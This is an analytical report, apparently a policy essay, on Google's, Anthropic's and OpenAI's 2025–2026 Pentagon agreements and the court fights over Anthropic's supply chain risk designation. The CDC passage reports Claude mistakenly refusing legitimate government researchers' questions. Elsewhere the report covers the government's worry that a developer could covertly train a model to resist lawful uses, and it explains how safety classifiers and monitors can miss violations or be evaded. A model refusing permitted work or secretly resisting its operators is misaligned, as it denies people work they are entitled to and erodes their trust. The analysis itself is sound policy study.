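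Google was one of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Kelly (2025), a Google vice president for federal business, described the award as building on a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon", so the company did not see itself as returning after a complete break. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Gemini was available on the Pentagon's internal portal for generative AI before ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in August 2026. Stanley has said that Gemini saves military staff thousands of hours a week, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

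Turner writes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. He adds that a company can review a project in this way only if it knows what the project is for, and a contract that permits every lawful use does not specify that.

### The 2026 agreement for classified use

In late April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" terms. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify The Information's report. Google's public-sector unit described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. The contract was still secret in September, so the more detailed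 terms below come from press accounts.

According to the agreement, Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either one "without appropriate human oversight". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, takes this to mean that such uses would be unwelcome but thinks they would not breach the contract. It also cites Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, who points out that "appropriate human oversight" need not require a person to intervene between when a target is identified and when the order to fire is given.

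Even if these terms were binding, they would probably permit the kind of work Google left in 2018. An officer who approves targets marked by software is providing some form of human oversight, and the Pentagon could argue that this oversight is appropriate. IBTimes UK notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets independently.

The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". In theory, the company could still object to an illegal use if it learned of one.

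Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to The Information. This removes much of the protection that built-in refusals would otherwise give under an "all lawful uses" contract. Bullock told Nolan that if a technical safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full discretion over its safeguards.

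Google says it shares a public and private "consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a spokesperson who listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as areas where the company helps government agencies. Google expects these uses, and they may well make up most of the work, but the reported terms do not limit the Pentagon to them.

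### How staff responded in 2026

More than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google signed the agreement the day they sent the letter. They argued mainly that Google's own representatives could not know how the military used the technology on a classified network, so Google could avoid a part in serious harm only by rejecting all such work. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously.

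Turner had tried to get better terms before the signing. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafted a 25-page framework of contract language and oversight rules. Under the framework, a review body would have advised the company on contracts. Executives could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed that they had. The body could have delayed a deal by at most 10 days. The plan was meant to embarrass executives who ignored the company's ethical commitments, but not to let employees block a sale.

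Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. According to Turner, they never gave him an assessment, and senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner lost the internal argument and his account is one-sided, but the reported contract does lack the binding limits he had asked for.

Turner left in June. According to Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, a Google director also resigned that month over the Pentagon contracts. Dean left later in the summer, but Turner says no public information links his departure to the agreement.

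Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and only limited visibility into them. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its acceptable use policies and AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

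As far as outsiders can tell, none of this has changed the agreement, though in 2018 a petition and a few resignations had been enough. Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the difference. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to replace. Google never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating or had signed the agreement, so many did not know there was anything to oppose. After Maven, the company also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to a former employee who resigned over the project. Google could also point out in 2026 that several rivals had accepted similar terms and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing.

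### What leaving changed

Supporters of engagement say that a company that leaves gives up its influence without stopping the work. Google's departure did not stop Maven. The military was using the system in operations by 2021, and five years later it helped direct a large bombing campaign. The departure may have slowed the programme, but any delay was temporary.

The loss of influence is much harder to establish, because nobody knows what Google would have achieved by staying. Its engineers might have insisted on better testing, or on a limit to how many targets an officer may approve in an hour. But the Pentagon might equally have agreed to such limits and later dropped them, or given the targeting functions to Palantir while Google went on labelling images.

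The 2026 agreement is the nearest thing to a test of the idea that a supplier can obtain limits from the inside, and it gives that idea little support. Google already had a Pentagon contract, and Gemini was in daily military use. Google also employed people who had publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, including Hassabis and Dean. Turner argues that if their presence could not secure one binding provision in this deal, it is unlikely to do so in another. However, Google was negotiating two months after the government had moved to exclude Anthropic for insisting on limits, and OpenAI and xAI had already signed up. A supplier in 2018 faced neither pressure, so it might have obtained more.

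Critics of military work argue instead that a departure can change a company's rules and the public debate. Google's rules did change, and for almost seven years it had a published list of weapons and surveillance work that it would not do. In 2018 it also gave up its bid for a contract worth far more than most defence contracts. The debate spread beyond Google. By May 2018 technology workers had started a petition that was also aimed at IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and later that year Microsoft had to defend its own military work in public.

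But these effects came from the protest at least as much as from the departure. Employees forced Google both to leave Maven and to write the principles, and the company could have adopted the principles while keeping the contract. The principles were also a safety commitment that Google could change by itself, so they depended on continued pressure. Google rewrote them once its staff had less leverage and its rivals were selling to the Pentagon.

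The departure also affected how the Pentagon saw Google. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. Their concern grew after Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and some in the administration worried that the company could withdraw again. This reputation is a disadvantage for a company that wants military work, and it gave the Pentagon a reason to want terms that would leave Google little say over later uses. Six weeks after the report, Google reportedly accepted an agreement that gives it no veto and lets the government have filters adjusted.

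## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits the company could not enforce technically

When Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, the Pentagon had already moved to exclude Anthropic for refusing similar terms. The dispute was about two restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy that the company could not enforce with software. Officials nevertheless argued that Anthropic might interfere with military operations, and in September a federal appeals court held that their concern was reasonable.

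### What Anthropic could see and stop

Defence and intelligence agencies first used Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, according to Judge Lin's March *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

Besides its training and usage policy, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that much less of this protection applied to Claude Gov. Instead of the real-time safeguards, Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block a request or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot read the scores, though they might help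 the Pentagon if its own staff check them.

The usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

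Anthropic could therefore penalize a forbidden use, for example by refusing to supply the next model, but only if it heard about the use from someone else. It told the court that it could not enforce the policy technologically, so it apparently did not expect Claude Gov's training to block the two forbidden uses reliably.

### Claude in military operations

An Anthropic executive brought up a military operation with a company that supplies operational support software to the Pentagon, and the government later used the comment in its case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in March 2026 that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" in warfighting systems during active operations, and that the existing contract clearly permitted that use. In a later court declaration, he said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper.

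Anthropic says it did not object. Amodei told the Pentagon so before the government acted against the company, and the government did not dispute this in court. The August order names neither the operation nor the software company. Judge Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, had a legal or moral concern, or meant something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

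The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage an operation. It is better evidence that a supplier who questions one operation might decline to support the next. But a supplier without access to usage records has few ways to learn how its system was used except by asking, and the government's reaction gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

The war with Iran began within days of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models to help identify targets, which suggests that the military was relying on Claude while officials were arranging to remove it. The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according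 to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic could not check whether officers made those decisions. If they did, the reported use probably complied with the company's policy, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but not help in finding targets.

### How the negotiations failed

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed making Claude available on GenAI.mil, the department's internal portal for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

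Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. During these talks, on 9 January, Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order in a section of a memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After the order, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to the department's own rule, so Michael probably had less room to compromise.

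Amodei gave practical reasons for the two limits. He warned that autonomous weapons would be unreliable and argued that surveillance with Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in its own operations. The company also had a moral reason, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its values and erode its founding purpose. This moral objection would have remained even if better models or joint testing had resolved the practical concerns.

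The two sides also disagree about an offer to make exceptions. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

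Michael's account still supports one of the government's better arguments. If officers have to telephone a company during an operation to get an exception to a ban, the company's answer may decide whether the operation goes ahead. A firm ban would at least have let commanders plan without Claude. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by granting an exception in advance for a specified kind of mission.

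Both sides made their positions public while the talks continued. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael each complained about the "noise".

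On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not say the model was unsafe or open to tampering. He said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened that the Pentagon might designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

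These threats contradict each other, because one would have removed Claude from military systems as a danger to national security and the other would have kept it there as essential to that security. A government can consistently regard a product as essential and its supplier as unreliable, and depending on the product makes an unreliable supplier more worrying. But forcing an unwilling Anthropic to keep supplying the model would have been a strange response to any fear that the company would secretly corrupt it.

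Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

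Several agencies cut off access within hours. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears about being associated with it, and the company said billions in revenue were at stake.

Talks continued after the public break. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

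### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made the designation under two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. This is the main reason Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
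| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Position in November 2026 | Unlawful, with a permanent injunction in force | Upheld 2–1, with a request for rehearing pending |

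The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that outsiders cannot fully inspect how they work. He also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation if the Pentagon crossed one of the company's red lines. He wrote that this risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, again when it asked for an approval role, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

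The government later made a version of this argument that does not depend on remote access. Anthropic decides how to train each new model, and it openly opposes some lawful military uses. It could train the next version to resist those uses without telling the Pentagon, whatever the contract said. Tests before deployment may not include the situation in which the model fails, and a lawsuit afterwards would not help the troops who had relied on the model.

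Anthropic's argument partly supports this. Amodei justified the limits by saying the company understood its models' unusual failures. If the developer knows more about these failures than the customer does, the customer has to trust the developer to report them honestly. The Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic to do so.

### The district court: retaliation and no back door

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found no evidence that the company could interfere with a deployed model. Anthropic had given detailed evidence that it lacked the access to do so, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that real-time access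 was not the department's "true concern".

Lin also rejected the narrower argument about a corrupted future version of Claude. Each new model is tested before approval with prompts that imitate its intended uses, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the government's claim that it could not trust the company.

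Lin held that Congress aimed the 2010 law at hidden acts such as inserting malicious code. In her reading, a supplier does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms, even stubbornly. She thought a broader reading would let a defence secretary apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow its own procedures. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found only standard phrases stating that none were available. The regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead, on the first working day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

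Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael cited its public statements in his memorandum as a reason for the increased risk. The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused privately, and that it had tolerated the company's safety advocacy for years. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had supplied Claude under the same two restrictions for about two years and had received security clearance and praise during that time. Officials raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

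Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same week, so the timing alone does not show which explanation is right. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government's explanation, since he tied the penalty to whether Anthropic accepted the term. The language and scope of the announcements support Lin's. The ban covered agencies with no military role, as well as contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with defence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order this wider boycott.

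Lin also pointed to the government's later conduct. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and the White House discussed working with the company on it. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. Lin thought these dealings were hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would poison its software.

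Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. With notice, the company could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models. She ruled against Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court: training as a source of risk

Anthropic challenged the second designation in a different court because the 2018 law lets an excluded supplier petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The panel compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during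 a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

The judges' questions at the May hearing foreshadowed the result. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

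The panel upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Katsas writing the opinion. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. The majority resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because of the national security concerns.

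Anthropic argued that the 2018 law covers only malicious conduct. The words "otherwise manipulate" end a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so the company read them as covering acts of the same kind. The majority read "manipulate" more broadly, to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the opinion as saying that, on this reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

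The majority ruled for the Pentagon without finding that Anthropic was hostile. It did not dispute Lin's conclusions that the company had no bad motive and that the 2010 law required one. Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. Under her reading, the Pentagon could not have used either law against a supplier that openly refused a contract term.

By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority held that this did not matter. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates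 and gave weight to the company's disagreement with the government's "AI-first" strategy.

According to Steptoe, the majority considered two events evidence of a real risk. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

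Both pieces of evidence have weaknesses. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. They show that Anthropic's training can make Claude decline legitimate government work by mistake, but they are much weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which the Pentagon tested separately. If the second event is the executive's comment to the software company, the majority's description is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

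The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It agreed that the company had engaged in protected speech and had suffered the kind of harm the law requires, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation. In its view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, and the government may exclude a supplier for that reason. Lin had concluded from the same facts that the public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties. The courts read "supply chain risk" differently because the two laws are worded differently, but that does not explain why they disagreed about Hegseth's reasons.

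The D.C. Circuit and Lin also disagreed about the lack of notice. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure was harmless because a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It accepted that the war with Iran had made the matter urgent and noted that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards. Lin had rejected the harmless-error argument under the 2010 law, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, however committed he seemed.

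### What the ruling means for a developer's influence

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning creates a difficult choice for a developer that wants its limits to last. Anthropic's remaining influence over Claude Gov came from the training it completed before delivery. In the California case, the company's lack of access helped it disprove the claim of a back door, but the D.C. Circuit treated training as enough to make the company a potential risk even without access.

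Every developer has this kind of influence, because a model's behaviour comes from its training. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" could still deliver a model that unexpectedly declines a lawful request, and under the majority's reading the Pentagon might exclude that company too, whatever its intentions. The same argument may apply more strongly to a supplier that runs filters on its own cloud, because it has even more control over the model's behaviour.

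A defender of the ruling could answer that Anthropic had announced which lawful uses it opposed, so it had a stronger motive than its rivals to train a model that resists those uses, and that the Pentagon should not have to wait for a failure in combat before acting. This is a sensible reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for a designation that also bars the company from working as a subcontractor and labels it a national security risk, especially when Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. Lin replied that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has excluded.

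Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the ruling might extend beyond AI. The firm asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without adequate protection, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off a government customer that had not paid. The majority's reading may not cover these cases in practice, since a court would still have to find the Pentagon's concern reasonable. But the majority did not require intent to harm, and either supplier could affect a military system without it.

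A developer could reduce the uncertainty by specifying before the sale which requests its model will decline. The Pentagon could then test those refusals and decide whether to accept them. Neither side would have to rely entirely on trust, although tests would still miss some mistaken refusals like those at the CDC. This would work only if the Pentagon were willing to buy a model with known refusals, and the "any lawful use" order suggests it may not be.

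### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the Pentagon ignored the law's notice requirements, that the decision conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process rulings, and that the majority overlooked plain evidence of retaliation.

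Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The former officials' support complicates the government's claim that national security favours the designation, though courts usually give more weight to the judgment of current officials.

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance for the full court to settle, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The majority relied on the wording of the 2018 law and the details of one contract dispute, which gives that argument some support. However, the law covers "any person", so the majority's interpretation could affect many other suppliers.

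Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

In the meantime, the California injunction blocks the wider boycott and the designation under the 2010 law, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the 2018 law. This exclusion does not automatically apply to every contractor, and Mondaq advises that contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. According to Steptoe, by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

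## OpenAI's classified agreement: limits enforced through the cloud

On 27 February 2026, the day the government moved to exclude Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI planned to run the models and their safeguards itself, which would give it technical control that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov.

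OpenAI announced three red lines for the Pentagon's use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those of a "social credit" system that rates citizens. The company published excerpts from the contract and added new clauses on 2 March. Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts were by then asking whether the law left a gap for large-scale analysis of Americans' data. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept.

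### What each safeguard could catch

OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices. The company concludes that the models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. This is a good argument about a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio link.

However, a cloud model can do much of the work behind an attack before a drone takes off. It could compare satellite images, rank possible targets and assign a drone to each one. A different program on the drone, which the cloud model could have helped write, could then carry out the attack. A weapon with a working data link could also send sensor data to the cloud and receive instructions back.

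The contracts that OpenAI and three other companies signed in July 2025 listed "autonomous systems" among the areas where the Pentagon hoped to refine the companies' models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that the contracts cast some doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. "Autonomous systems" could also include unarmed vehicles, so the phrase is weak evidence that anyone planned to use the models in weapons.

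Cloud deployment alone does nothing to prevent surveillance, since analysts already process large collections of data in data centres. OpenAI relies on its safety stack, including classifiers it can update, to enforce its red line on surveillance. The company says it keeps full discretion over this stack, will not supply models with the "guardrails off", and can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

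A classifier can catch a forbidden use if the request or the answer reveals it. A classifier for domestic surveillance would probably stop an analyst who asks the model to use phone location records to name everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. But if the analyst asks the model to match two tables of device numbers and coordinates, the classifier may be unable to tell whose phones they are. An analyst doing permitted foreign intelligence work might send the same request.

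Limits on weapons are even harder to enforce, because OpenAI does not forbid all help with targeting. A classifier can detect a request to rank targets, but the request is a violation only if a machine then acts on the list without an officer judging each target. The model may have no record of what happens after it produces the list. High-stakes decisions raise the same problem, since a model that scores travellers for possible detention gives the same score whether an official reviews it or a computer orders the detention at once. The safety stack would be more likely to detect a violation if the model itself sent the order through connected software, because the logs could then include the command.

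Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter more when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that military staff send 100,000 requests a day and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find nine violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If it blocked every flagged request, it would stop about 110 legitimate requests for each forbidden one. If it only raised alerts, someone with a security clearance would have to check about 1,000 a day. Either result would give the Pentagon a reason to ask for looser settings.

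Users may also find ways around the filters. Harris and Cho cite a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that safeguards were improving but that every system it tested had vulnerabilities.

How much OpenAI can see depends on where the cloud servers are. Its announcement does not name the cloud's operator or explain how an alert would leave a classified network. If the servers are inside a government network, only cleared staff can read the logs. The Pentagon might also insist on testing a new classifier before it takes effect, as it does with new versions of Claude. In that case, OpenAI would decide what the classifier should block but would need the Pentagon's cooperation to install it.

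OpenAI's cleared staff could notice things that software misses. The agreement provides for forward-deployed engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". An engineer at a military headquarters might learn that officers approve the model's target lists without reading them, which nobody could tell from a log of prompts. But engineers see only the teams they work with, and their main job is to make the system useful to those teams. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how many people will do this work, whether the researchers read usage records, or whether anyone on site has the authority to stop a particular use.

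### What the published clauses forbid

The contract terms matter most for uses that the software cannot detect. Some of these terms are narrower than OpenAI's summary suggests. According to the summary, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the contract, the system may not "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore does not apply to weapons that no law, regulation or policy requires humans to control.

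Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that no policy requires further human control over an autonomous weapon once senior officials have approved it. They could also argue that a model does not direct a weapon "independently" while an officer is supervising. Similarly, the ban on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already require a human decision-maker's approval.

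In July OpenAI published principles for its national security work that explain what it means by human judgment. Under these principles, people need not decide on "every discrete system action", but they must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target and the limits on time and area. A weapon that chose individual targets within limits an officer had set might meet this test. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it require closer scrutiny.

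These principles are close to the Pentagon's own directive and looser than the red line announced in February. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the company's existing Pentagon work and calls the February restrictions consistent with them. A contract can be stricter than a company's general principles and still be consistent with them, so this statement does not settle how OpenAI reads the weapons clause.

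The surveillance terms improved on 2 March. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Axios, this did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. The new version says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another clause records the Pentagon's understanding that this wording prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information.

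On paper, this closes much of the gap that worried Amodei, because the Pentagon has agreed not to use OpenAI's models to track Americans with purchased records. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An analyst studying a foreign network might collect the messages of Americans in contact with it, and the Pentagon could call this incidental. OpenAI would have to show what the analyst intended, which is much harder than showing what data they used.

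The new clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon might read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The explicit mention of purchased data is a good argument against that reading, because it would add little if the ban only repeated existing law.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. This excludes one of the most likely users for large-scale surveillance, since the NSA collects communications and electronic signals. Altman said that serving these agencies would require another contract change, which gives OpenAI a chance to refuse. But the published clauses do not contain the assurance. They do include rules for "intelligence activities", so intelligence staff elsewhere in the military can apparently still use the models. For example, the writer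 Jack Poulson has reported on an OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command, which is a military command and not an intelligence agency.

If the Pentagon breaks these terms, OpenAI can end the contract. This would be a serious step, but it depends on OpenAI finding out about the breach and on both sides agreeing on what the disputed clause means.

### Whether the contract fixes current law in place

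An agreement that relies on existing law can weaken if that law changes. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its models would still have to meet the current standards even if Congress or the Pentagon later loosened them.

The published excerpts support this claim only in part. They cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clauses name laws such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but a year in a law's title does not normally exclude later amendments. The Pentagon could also take the contract's phrase "applicable law" to mean the law in force when it uses the system. An unpublished clause may settle the matter in OpenAI's favour.

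The difference could soon matter, because the White House has ordered a revision of the directive. Under the wording OpenAI published, the 2023 testing requirement would probably still apply to its models, but a new policy on human control might replace the old one.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, gave The Intercept (2026) two possible explanations for the mismatch between the red lines and the contract. OpenAI might know that the red lines are "fake" and want them for public relations, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon, which would suggest poor negotiating. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the agreement rushed. His first announcement also left room for different understandings. He wrote that the Pentagon agrees with OpenAI's principles and "reflects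 them in law and policy" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models*, 2026). Officials could take this to mean that the contract requires nothing new of them.

An exchange on X about purchased data suggests that OpenAI's staff were also unsure of the law. Asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan, an OpenAI official, replied that the Pentagon has no legal authority to do so. The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The mistake matters less since the 2 March wording, which addresses such data directly. But if OpenAI had relied on the law alone, it would have depended on a prohibition that the Pentagon did not believe existed.

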